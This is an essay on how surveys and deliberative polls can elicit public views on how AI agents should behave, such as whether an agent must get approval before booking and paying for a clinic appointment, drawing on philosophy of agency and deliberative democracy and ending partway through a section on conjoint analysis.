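# Public deliberation and surveys as ways to find out how people want AI systems to behave

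## What is being asked, and what would make an answer usable

Developers of AI systems have to decide how those systems behave in cases where people disagree, and some now ask the public about such cases. The two main ways to ask are surveys, in which people answer without discussing the questions with others, and deliberation, in which people give reasons, hear objections and may revise their views. The answers can become a value target, meaning the answer, rule or principle that developers build or train an AI system to follow. Some philosophers hold that people have no settled intentions about such cases until they have stated and defended them in front of others. If they are right, the answers people give in a survey are not yet their settled views.

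AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have made this a practical question. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 503 people from the United States and India deliberate on how agents should act, in a project with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the risky tasks if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action.

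### One booking, two ways of asking

Suppose an AI agent has found an open appointment at a clinic and can book it and pay the fee from its user's account. Should it get the user's final approval first?

Both answers already exist in software. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should seek confirmation, describes the agents of its time as mostly finishing a task before the user inspects the result. *Morae* (2025), a study of agents that pause for user choices, reprints a prompt from a public code repository with the opposite rule. The agent must ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases and appointments, but not before intermediate steps such as filling a cart. This prompt is a value target in its plainest form, a few lines someone wrote that determine what the agent does in the clinic example.

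A survey would describe the booking and offer a choice of answers. The questionnaire in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), for example, is about an agent that adds study sessions to a calendar. One question asks participants how they would want the next session handled if they were really delegating the task. They can choose "Propose it first and wait for me to accept" or "go ahead without asking, then tell me". Another asks them to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate the agent's conduct was for the user in the example. Participants can also give reasons, but don't have to.

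The survey result is a percentage. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked something close to the clinic question when it surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries about agents that handle money, suggest medical actions or organise family logistics. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, it reports that around eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting, even if it works more slowly.

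That figure measures a stated preference, which is what people say they want, as opposed to what their choices show. It also concerns a hypothetical case, a described situation that respondents judge without being in it. They could ask for caution without losing an appointment because the agent stopped to check.

The percentage also averages over the different bookings that respondents imagined. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), fifteen annotators played a shopper from a written profile and chose the furthest step they would allow an agent to take alone: not buying, confirming first, or buying automatically. They most often chose "confirm first", but their choices shifted with the quality of the product information, the return policy, the price relative to the shopper's own limit, and the time pressure. Booking at a clinic that lets patients cancel for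 free may well deserve a different rule from booking at one that keeps a deposit, and a single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish the two.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers would ask a sample of the population the same question before and after giving them balanced briefing materials, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% want final approval before the discussion and 65% after it, and that several groups worried about losing the slot while the user was in a meeting and decided to require approval only above a certain fee. The developer would then have two percentages and some of the reasons for the change, and those reasons would give a more exact rule than either percentage.

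Participants in the real forum and the real survey both favoured approval, but the questions differed. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people to weigh permission against speed. At the forum, people raised approval as a condition for letting agents handle medical and financial tasks at all. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also describes final approval as a safeguard that made people more open to agents acting on their own. So "people want approval" can mean that they want to restrict agents, or that they would let agents do more if approval were required.

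### What "what people want" could mean

Even a perfectly recorded answer doesn't settle what the agent should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates. The definitions below come from that paper, and the booking examples are illustrations.

| Target | What the agent follows | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's literal words | Told to get the first free appointment, it books one at any price |
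| Expressed intentions | What the user meant | It looks for the first appointment the user can afford and reach |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows | It stops asking, because the user has always approved within a second |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | It asks, because a user who knew about the cancellation fee would want to be asked |
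| Interests | What is objectively good for the user | It books the check-up that the user keeps putting off |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | It leaves an urgent slot to a sicker patient |

Gabriel argues that instructions fail because an agent can take them too literally, and that intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour is poor evidence of what a person wants, since many different goals could explain it, and it gives little guidance on rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that hurt them. Relying on the preferences people would have if they were informed fixes some of these problems, but somebody then has to correct people's actual wishes, and a fully informed person can still want something cruel. Interests are an incomplete guide because something can be good for a person without that person being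 entitled to it. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these elements, which leaves the problem of who chooses the principles.

A stated preference about a hypothetical case is evidence about one of the targets on the list, but is not itself one of them. It isn't an instruction, because the respondent is not using the agent, or a revealed preference, because the respondent has made no real choice. Which target it is evidence about depends on the question. Asking "How would you want this handled?" comes closest to the respondent's intentions, while asking "How should agents handle this?" invites a moral belief about everybody's agents. Deliberation is an attempt to get at informed preferences, and one attraction it has over Gabriel's filter is that the participants make the corrections themselves.

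Developers often substitute one target for another. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes the common assumption that a system which follows people's preferences will thereby follow their values. The clinic case shows how that assumption can fail. A person may want final approval because they believe nobody else should spend their money, or because agents in 2026 still make mistakes. The percentage who want final approval is the same whichever reason they have, but ten thousand faultless bookings would remove only the second.

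### Six tests

A developer who builds on an answer needs some assurance that it reflects the views of the people who gave it, rather than the influence of the questionnaire, the moderator or the week's news. Six tests cover most of what can go wrong.

1. The answer recurs when the question is repeated. An agent will apply the rule to thousands of bookings over many months, and preferences, as Li notes, can be fleeting. The check has to follow individuals. If 80% ask for approval in March and 80% in June, as many as 40% of the sample could have changed sides in between, half of them in each direction, without moving the total.

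2. The answer survives rewording. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which the share of American adults saying that AI is moving too fast or should slow down ran from 55% to 77%. Each pollster worded the question differently. This was no controlled experiment, and differences in timing or sampling may account for part of the gap, but a developer who had seen only one of the five polls would not have known how wide the range was. The test concerns words and not facts. "Get your approval" and "interrupt you for confirmation" describe the same event and should draw the same answer, while a change from a refundable fee to a non-refundable one is a good reason to answer differently.

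3. The answer survives information and objections. Somebody who wants approval for every payment should hear that the slot may go to another patient while the agent waits. They should also hear that people who face many prompts may start approving them unread. An answer that gives way at the first such point was a poor basis for a rule. Revising it is no failure, however. The person who moves from "always ask" to "ask above a certain fee" has arrived at a considered judgement, the answer a person gives after information, reflection and exposure to objections, and that later answer is the one to test.

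4. Independent groups reach it. One roomful of people can follow its most confident member, or a slanted briefing. If separate groups with different moderators and materials come to the same rule, those explanations lose force. The agreement between the November 2025 forum and the Collective Intelligence Project's survey is weaker support than it looks on this score. The Collective Intelligence Project fed its survey findings into the forum, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names it among the organisations that vetted the briefing materials.

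5. People still endorse the answer when they see the behaviour. A rule can sound right in a description and grate in use, or fail to do what its supporters expected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which some of its actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who set standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask". Asked at the time, they then let many of the unrequested actions through. Perhaps they were content with those actions, or perhaps they clicked too fast. In either case the wish to be asked had left the harder question, what the agent may do, for later.

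6. Those asked represent those affected. A national sample represents a nation, while the clinic rule bears hardest on people who book often, people who cannot absorb a mistaken charge, and carers who book for somebody else. A thousand respondents across 70 countries come to about fourteen per country, enough for a rough global figure and far too few for a rule in any one place. Shimizu and colleagues learned a good deal about the conditions for approval from fifteen annotators, two of them authors of the paper, but those fifteen stand for no population. The gap can affect the content of the rules. Li cites work by Bergman and colleagues with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose discussions produced rules that differed from the developers' own.

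The tests conflict in practice. A survey can reach a large and varied sample cheaply, which helps with representation, but respondents don't hear objections to their views. In deliberation they do, but it takes hours of each participant's time, so the sample is usually smaller and leans towards people willing to attend.

An answer could pass all six and still be wrong. In a hypothetical society, most people, women included, hold that an agent must get a husband's approval before it books a medical appointment for his wife. They say so every year, however the question is worded, and even after hearing the objections. Separate groups agree, people approve of the agent when they watch it work, and the sample is flawless. None of this makes the rule just. Gabriel explains that nobody can work out what ought to be done merely by studying what people do or already believe, because people can be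 mistaken. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little, which would explain why the wives in the example agree.

The tests support a narrower claim, that people really hold the view and have kept it under pressure. Gabriel would consider that valuable. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that people who reasonably disagree about morality can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He also allows for limits on what an AI system may do, whatever its user wants, and the husband's veto is a case that calls for such a limit.

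### The survey inside a deliberative poll

A survey result and the result of a different group's deliberation are a poor basis for comparing the two methods, because the people differ, and usually the question wording and the date do too. A deliberative poll avoids most of these problems because it includes a survey. Participants answer the questions separately before any briefing or discussion, then answer the same questions again afterwards.

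Outside events can still change opinion between the waves, so the better polls add a control group that answers the questions without deliberating. In the invented example, the deliberators fell from 80% to 65%. Suppose a control group went from 80% to 76% over the same weeks, perhaps after news of a botched payment. The difference in differences is the deliberators' change minus the control group's change, or −15 − (−4) = −11 percentage points. Without the control group, an analyst would have attributed the full 15-point fall to deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* records that the lab used control groups in October 2025 for a poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado.

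The comparison cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, because deliberators get all three together. A gap of 11 points would not show whether talking to other people made the difference or whether reading the briefing alone at home would have been enough. Testing the philosophers' claim about stating intentions in front of others requires knowing which. The control group can also be used to measure how firmly people held their answers before any discussion. If its members answer twice with no deliberation in between, the share who change sides provides that measure.

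## The argument that people settle what they want by stating it to others

Most people who answer a question about AI agents paying clinic fees have never had an agent pay for anything, and may have no view until somebody asks. Several writers have made parts of the argument that people can settle on a view only by defending it to others, but nobody seems to have combined these parts and applied the argument to AI systems. This section reconstructs the argument from work on agency, democracy and decision-making, most of which dates from the 1970s to the 1990s and is not about AI.

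### The argument in seven steps

1. People have no settled intentions about unfamiliar cases. The psychologist Paul Slovic holds a version of this about preferences, and the political theorist Bernard Manin holds one about citizens at the start of a debate.
2. The way somebody asks for an answer therefore helps to form it. This is also Slovic's view, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend it to people's dealings with AI systems.
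3. When people put into words what they want, and why, they change what they want. The philosopher Charles Taylor holds this, in *What is human agency?*, about the things people care about most.
4. They cannot finish the job alone. They have to justify the answer to others and hear objections. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds this about moral norms, and Manin holds something milder about laws.
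5. People who do this together come away with an intention, which is more than an informed opinion. The philosopher Henry Richardson holds this about democratic decisions.
6. Developers should use only settled intentions as value targets. None of these writers holds this.
7. Therefore only answers that people have articulated in public can be value targets.

The word "only" in the conclusion depends on the claim that people cannot settle such matters alone and on the claim that developers may use nothing less than a settled intention. If either claim is dropped, a survey, or reading the briefing materials alone at home, might be good enough.

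In writing about AI, the closest match to this argument is John P. Nelson's essay *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2026). Nelson describes opinion polls as snapshots of an issue in flux. He recommends deliberative methods because they give people time to articulate their priorities and reasons, and he expects the resulting positions to change less. He also writes that people settle on values only through the negotiation and experimentation of politics. But he thinks the values behind people's opinions stay fairly constant while the opinions shift, so he still sees a use for surveys and would like pollsters to ask about those values directly. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported values such as freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety.

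Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach part of the same conclusion for a different reason. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and they want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on those standards. They want negotiation mainly because people disagree, a reason that would apply even if everyone knew beforehand exactly what they wanted.

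### Preferences that people make up as they answer

Much of Slovic's evidence comes from experiments on gambling. In those reviewed in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet when asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each was worth. No single ranking of the two bets is consistent with both answers. Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while they respond, and rely on whatever the task makes prominent. Naming a price, for example, draws attention to the prize money.

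This supports the first two steps, but it gives little support to the idea that people need an audience. Slovic, Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein had already proposed a remedy in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993). They wrote that people who elicit values should work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is there, and more like architects, who build something defensible. In their method, an analyst helps people break a hard question into parts, weigh the parts and put them together again. Someone who books appointments for her elderly father could work through the clinic question this way without anyone having to raise objections, by weighing the fee, the risk of losing the slot and the nuisance of the prompt.

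In a workshop paper that reports no new experiment, Kanwal and Tran draw on findings from psychology, economics and sociology to argue that AI researchers are wrong to treat a preference as something fixed that they can infer. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the odds are the same. Choosing something can also make people like it more, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with, as many people's preferences about a booking agent are.

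They express the point as a model. At time t there is a state of the world x (the free slot, the fee), the person's preferences θ, which run from passing urges to lasting values, and the person's beliefs b about the world. The AI system takes an action a, such as booking. It does so within an interaction structure m, such as the wording and timing of its prompts. What comes next depends on all five:

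(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The usual set-up treats preferences as a fixed standard outside the formula. Here θ appears on both sides, so the system's behaviour helps produce the preferences by which people will later judge it. If an agent sends dozens of one-tap prompts a week, a user who wanted to be asked may stop wanting it. A developer who then measures that user's preferences is partly measuring the effect of the prompts. Questionnaires and weekend discussions are also interaction structures, so deliberation is not a neutral way to measure what people prefer.

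### What changes when people find the words

Taylor published the first version of his essay in 1976 and revised it for his *Philosophical Papers* of 1985. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Taylor adds that people regard some desires as worthier than others, which he calls strong evaluation. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) gives the example of someone at the beach who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry just because they feel like it, but then abandons the ice cream to save a drowning child because they think that desire is worthier.

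Taylor argues that when people try to say why one thing is worth more than another, they are trying to be faithful to a sense of importance that they cannot yet express. But the words they find also shape that sense and make it "something different from what it was before". His example is a man struggling with his weight. If a friend persuades him to see this as a trade-off between satisfactions rather than a matter of dignity, he experiences the struggle differently.

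Something similar could happen to the woman who books for her father. She arrives at a forum disliking the idea that an agent might pay without asking, and thinks this is because she worries about money. Another participant talks about people spending in someone else's name, and she recognises her own objection. By the end of the day she no longer minds small payments from her own account, but she objects to every payment from her father's. It would be odd to say either that she was only reporting this rule more accurately than before or that the discussion had put it in her mind.

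Taylor's account covers fewer cases than the argument needs. Much of what agents do is closer to the ice cream example. Few people see a question of worth in whether an agent asks before or after adding a study session to a calendar, and where they see none, articulation in his sense has nothing to transform. Taylor also doesn't claim in the essay that articulation requires an audience. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he holds that people acquire the language for judgements of worth only in conversation, but someone who has acquired it can presumably use it alone, in a diary for instance. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves the notion of articulation "woefully under-articulated", which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a method of public consultation on it.

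### Why the others have to be there

In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), Manin argued against an assumption he found in both Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Rawls, that citizens already know what they want when they start making a decision. He thought that they start with some wishes, some information and a fair number of contradictions, and discover where their own aims conflict by hearing other people's arguments. He concluded that the source of legitimacy is "not the predetermined will of individuals, but rather the process of its formation". He still kept the majority vote at the end, and held that a legitimate decision results from everyone's deliberation, even if it doesn't match everyone's will.

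Elster (1986) had drawn much the same contrast a year earlier. He set social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's given preferences into a collective decision, against a politics in which public discussion transforms those preferences. A survey about AI agents follows the first approach, since the developer takes people's answers as given and adds them up.

Habermas gives the strongest version of the argument that people need others to settle what they want. In *Discourse Ethics* (1983), he argues that people understand their own needs through values they share with a culture, so nobody can revise that understanding alone. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. People must actually hold these discussions, because someone who only imagines other people's replies may get them wrong. This demanding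 standard applies to norms that bind everybody, not to how one customer configures her own software.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), give a simpler reason for requiring people to state their wishes to others. They argue that citizens who impose their will on others owe them reasons they can understand. Using the decision to go to war as their example, they conclude that expressions of will, including votes, still need justification. On this view, the fact that eight in ten respondents want AI agents to ask before acting does not give the other two a reason to accept the prompts.

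Richardson's *Democratic Intentions* (1997) treats democratic debate as a way for citizens to form a joint intention about what they will do. They put forward proposals, discuss the merits, reach an informal agreement and then turn it into an official decision. Theorists of democracy tend to separate people's views about what is worth doing from their resolve to do it. An intention includes both, whereas a preference need not include the resolve.

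It is hard to see what the corresponding resolve would be when a company consults the public. The 503 people who deliberated about agents in November 2025 had nothing to carry out together afterwards. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, an essay about lawmakers' intentions, distinguishes between looking for a group's intention in the sum of what its members intend and looking for it in a legislature that remains stable over time. A forum does not last, so if it has an intention at all, somebody has to work it out by adding up the members' answers, as pollsters do.

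### Discovery, creation and commitment

All these writers expect people to change their answers as they explain them, but they are less clear about what kind of change this is. The woman at the forum might have discovered a preference she already had, created a new one, or committed herself to one in front of witnesses. Taylor leans towards both discovery and creation. Meijer records that by 1989 Taylor was describing strong evaluations as standards that "stand independent" of a person's own desires and choices, which makes them sound like things to discover.

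Richardson's critics have pressed him on the same point. Estlund (2005), in *What's so Rickety?*, a review of Richardson's book *Democratic Autonomy*, considers whether there is already an answer to what citizens ought to do before they decide. The summary of the book on Richardson's page of *Selected works in Political Philosophy* recommends "truth-oriented" deliberation, while his 2008 article is titled *Our Call: The Constitutive Importance of the People's Judgment*. He evidently wants citizens both to aim at a right answer and to play some part in making it right. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, has a similar difficulty. Fishkin and Mansbridge ask whether deliberative institutions could provide "more authentic public will formation", a phrase that suggests both that the public already has a will and that deliberation creates it.

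The distinction would be idle if it made no difference to what happens at a forum, but it does.

If people discover what they already wanted, random groups from the same population should reach similar results when given the same facts. Suppose 65% of all participants want approval after discussing it in groups of twelve. By chance alone, the standard deviation of the group percentages, the usual measure of their spread, would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 12), or about 14 points. A difference between one group with six members in favour and another with ten would therefore not be evidence that members influenced one another. If they did influence one another, the spread would grow by a factor of √(1 + 11ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. At ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 25 points. Organisers therefore need to publish the spread between groups,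 as well as the overall 65%, for readers to tell the two cases apart.

Groups can also converge without agreeing on an answer. Miller (1992) argues in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* that discussion tends to produce "single-peaked" preferences, where people arrange the options along the same line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Suppose participants in the clinic discussion rank three rules: the agent always asks, asks only above a fee limit, or never asks.

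| Participants | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Always, limit, never | Always, limit, never |
| One third | Limit, never, always | Limit, never, always |
| One third | Never, always, limit | Never, limit, always |

Before the discussion, two thirds prefer "always" to the limit, two thirds prefer the limit to "never", and two thirds prefer "never" to "always". Whichever rule the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. The people in the bottom row may rank the limit last because they dislike having to remember it. If the discussion convinces them that the real issue is how often the agent interrupts, they move the limit to second place, and it then beats each of the other rules by two to one. Nobody's first choice has changed, so a survey of first choices alone would show three equal thirds both before and after the discussion.

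If people create a preference by discussing it, the course of the discussion should affect what they end up wanting. One group might first hear from somebody whose father lost a specialist's appointment while an agent waited for permission, and another from somebody whom an agent charged twice. The first group might then set a high limit on the fees an agent can pay without asking, and the second a low one. Both could defend their choice. This difference may last if the groups are creating the preference. If they are discovering one they already had, the first story might still sway them, but its effect should fade once they have heard everything. Even if the groups agreed, they might have created the preference, because groups given the same briefing and experts may well construct the same one.

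If stating an answer creates a public commitment, people should hold to it more firmly afterwards, whether or not it is any better. Nelson expects considered positions to be steadier, but public commitment could make them steadier just as well as careful thought could. Asking the question again some months later would therefore not distinguish the two explanations. Organisers could learn more by changing the facts, for example by telling participants after the discussion that the clinic now refunds every cancelled booking. Somebody who wanted approval because of the cancellation fee should then care less about approval, while somebody who is sticking to what she told the group will find another reason to want it. Organisers could also choose at random who speaks, then compare participants who spoke up for an answer with those who heard the same discussion and kept quiet.

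### A new preference is poor evidence of an old one

Suppose a woman who uses an AI agent to make bookings for her father arrives at a weekend deliberation on Friday wanting the agent to ask for her approval before every payment. By Sunday, she wants it to ask only for payments above thirty dollars. If the deliberation created her second preference, that preference is not evidence of what she wanted before. The agent will go to millions of users who did not attend and are still in the position she was in on Friday.

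A defender of deliberation can answer that what the participant said on Friday is no closer to what she really wants than what she said later. If Slovic is right, she may have constructed her Friday answer in the few seconds after reading the question, whereas she constructed the later one with more facts and after hearing objections. The developer also needs a rule that people will stand by more than it needs a record of what they used to think, because the agent will act in the future.

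That is a good reply as far as it goes, but it leaves a great deal of power with whoever runs the weekend. Kanwal and Tran point out that a developer who aims only to satisfy expressed preferences cannot tell a system that respects people from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. The same goes for the organiser who picks the briefing and the experts. Their proposal for AI systems is to cap the influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and limit the total distance d between them over time:

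Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran also cap the size of any single step. In a deliberative poll, the control group could supply the baseline. But a forum that changes many minds uses up much of its allowance B, whether through good reasons or a slick presentation, so someone still has to judge which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran concede this. Their other conditions include that people should endorse the outcome from their later standpoint, and that the factual errors behind their preferences should not grow. The condition about errors is more useful for a forum, because organisers can test what participants know before and after, whereas people won over by a slick presentation will also endorse the result.

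A stricter approach would allow only rules that a person would accept both before and after the change. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar proposal by Carroll and colleagues, who look for policies that are at least as good as inaction when judged by any of the preferences a person might have. Inaction always passes this test, and they doubt that much else would. If on Friday the woman would have preferred no agent to one that paid without asking her, the thirty-dollar limit fails, even if she can defend it well on Sunday.

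Fishkin has long described the result of a deliberative poll as what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the question, and this is his answer about the users who stayed at home. His description assumes that the public would reach a single view. If separate, well-run forums reliably arrive at different rules depending on who spoke first, the public could reach several views, and the organiser has picked one without knowing it.

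### What people hide, and what they had already decided

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that social pressure can lead people to misrepresent what they want when they speak to others, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, someone who speaks in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on her reputation and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. In a large crowd, one person hardly affects the outcome, so her choice depends mainly on the other two.

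Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why so few people foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, and it also applies to small groups. Ten people at a table might all privately be willing to let an agent pay small fees without asking, but worry about seeming careless with money. The first will support the idea aloud even if nobody else does. The second needs to hear one other person support it, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. One after another, all ten speak up. A second table is identical except that the second person needs to hear two others instead of one. The first person speaks, nobody follows, and the moderator records nine apparent supporters of requiring approval for every fee.

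The people at the two tables hold identical private views but reach opposite public results. An analyst who saw only the public results would conclude that the course of the conversation had determined what people wanted. To test whether people create their preferences in discussion, the organisers therefore need private answers as well.

Deliberative polls collect private answers, since participants fill in the final questionnaire separately. This is a real protection, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument. If only publicly articulated answers could be value targets, the poll's result would not qualify, because participants give their answers privately after the public discussion. Separate questionnaires also can't make up for what people left out of the discussion, such as the case against constant prompts, which nobody hears at the second table. Kuran thinks that people who hide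 their views also hide what they know, and that everyone else's private opinions suffer as a result.

Habermas could reply that he did not mean discussions under this kind of pressure. He would be right, but no organiser can be sure that a discussion was free of it. Elster had a related worry, that unanimity can come from conformity as easily as from good argument. He would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it.

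The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different reason to doubt that people need to defend what they want in front of others. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. They make decisions in advance and base other plans on them, which works only if they don't reopen those decisions every time somebody mentions an alternative. A person who intends to take the train on Tuesday, and has arranged for a friend to meet it, no longer considers driving. This is an intention and more than a wish partly because the person doesn't readily reconsider it.

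By this standard, a person can have a settled intention that she has never stated to anyone. Perhaps the woman at the forum decided two years ago, after an expensive mistake with an automatic renewal, never again to let software pay for anything without asking her. She may have forgotten the details. If a moderator asks her to justify the rule and she does it badly, that shows only that she is out of practice at defending it. If she then gives it up, the organisers may record this as a considered judgement, while Bratman would think somebody had talked her out of a sound policy.

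But Bratman accepts that sensible people reconsider their intentions when something important changes, and an agent that compares refund terms and cancels on its own may be quite different from the software that caught her out. In a truly unfamiliar case, people also have no earlier intention to protect. Bratman's view therefore counts against the first step only for people who already have a policy, and organisers could find them by asking participants, before the briefing, whether they have ever decided how to handle such cases. His view is a stronger objection to the fourth step, because people can do all the settling he describes in private.

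Bratman denies that merely forming an intention can make a bad course of action reasonable. If it could, people could justify anything by first deciding to do it. His view therefore gives little support to those who value public commitment for its own sake. Announcing an intention to a group of strangers may make it harder to abandon, but doesn't strengthen the case for it.

### Is an answer about a hypothetical case an intention at all?

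A respondent who has no agent and no appointment to book cannot yet intend that the agent should do anything. At most she can form a conditional policy that if she ever uses such an agent, it must ask before paying. Bratman treats policies as general intentions that apply whenever a certain situation comes up, so hers would count as an intention. Users choose the same kind of policy in a settings menu.

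The first three steps of the argument apply well to conditional policies. People may not have a policy until somebody asks, the question may shape it, and they may understand it better after explaining it. The demand for public justification is much weaker here. Gutmann and Thompson require reasons from people who impose their will on others. The woman who wants to approve payments from her own account imposes nothing on others, unless a stranger loses the slot while the agent waits for her. She might learn something from a discussion, but she doesn't have to justify her choice to the other participants. The developer doesn't need them to agree either, since each user can choose a different setting.

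Often the answer is a judgement about other people. "Agents should ask before they pay" applies to everyone's agents, and a person can say it without planning to use one. The case for public justification is strongest here, because the developer may turn the judgement into a default that millions of people never change, or into a limit that they cannot change. Those people have a claim to hear the reasons and respond to them. But such a judgement is not an intention, and people do not have to create it by talking. It could be right or wrong before anyone discussed it. If so, agreement between separate groups would be some evidence that they had got it right.

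Questionnaires can easily confuse what people want for themselves with how they judge an agent's behaviour towards someone else. The calendar agent questionnaire covered both, and a person can, without contradiction, want the agent to ask her and also think it behaved well towards a user who had less time. The annotators who played a shopper from a written profile had a different task, which was to work out what an invented person would allow. It is doubtful that defending their answer in public could settle any intention of their own.

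Only someone in a position to act can have an intention in the full sense. A user who sets an agent's permissions before running it has such an intention. Members of a forum might have one too if the developer had promised in advance to adopt whatever rule they chose, because they would then be deciding what happens and could be in a position similar to that of Richardson's citizens. If the developer promises only to listen, participants can form judgements about what agents should do and policies for their own use, but only the developer can have an intention about how the agent will behave.

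## Surveys that ask once how AI should behave

A survey can collect judgements and personal policies of this kind from nearly two thousand people in under a week, taking each person only a few minutes. The form of the question determines what the survey records. For the clinic booking, a researcher could ask people to rate a proposal, for example by saying how important it is that an agent gets approval before it pays. She could also describe two agents and ask which they would prefer, or ask them to write down how they want an agent to behave.

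A rating records how much somebody cares about one thing, but they can rate everything else on the list just as highly. A choice between two cases shows what they would give up. A written answer shows what came to mind, and sometimes why, but somebody else has to interpret it.

### Rating a proposal

In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them when choosing AI services, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). These are the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets:

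| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 (1.28) | 5.14 (1.66) |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 (1.68) | 5.29 (1.75) |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 (1.61) | 4.75 (1.71) |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 (1.78) | 4.43 (1.69) |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that accuracy and safety have wide support, while people are more hesitant about goals that involve contested values. They think Americans gave higher ratings because AI is a bigger part of life in the United States. About 27% of the German respondents never used it at work or at home, compared with 11% of the Americans. The two samples also came from different survey companies, and people on one panel may generally give higher ratings. The last row counts against this second explanation,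 since the two countries hardly differ there.

The survey was also large enough to compare groups within each country. Women rated safety measures about half a point higher than men did, after allowing for age, education, politics and use of AI. Strong supporters of free speech rated safety measures slightly higher than others did, although earlier research on social media had often found them more hostile to moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard an AI system's output as speech.

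These ratings are harder to turn into a rule. The question was about choosing a service, and someone who would never ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions may not care whether her own chatbot refuses them, but may care a great deal whether other people's chatbots do. All four criteria also sound good, and none is presented with a drawback. If a user asks which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed, an accurate answer might prevent an accident or help someone do harm. A developer cannot work out from averages of 6.02 and 5.65 what the system should do in such a case.

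### Choosing between two described cases

Conjoint analysis makes people weigh one thing against another. Researchers describe two options that differ in several features, which a computer sets at random, and record which option each person picks.

In an invented example, a survey describes each agent by two features, whether it asks before it pays and whether it books at once or an hour later. Respondents see 400 pairs of agents, so 800 descriptions, and choose one agent from each pair.

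| Agent | Times shown | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, books at once | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Asks, books an hour later | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Doesn't ask, books at once | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Doesn't ask, books an hour later | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Respondents chose the agents that ask 250 times out of 400, or 62.5%, and the agents that don't ask 150 times out of 400, or 37.5%. The difference, 25 percentage points, is the average effect of asking on the choice:

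effect of asking = P(chosen | asks) − P(chosen | doesn't ask)

This works because the computer drew the features independently. Half the agents in each group book immediately, so a difference in speed cannot explain the gap. The same calculation for speed gives 65% − 35% = 30 points. In this example, people care somewhat more about speed than about being asked, which two separate ratings might not have shown.

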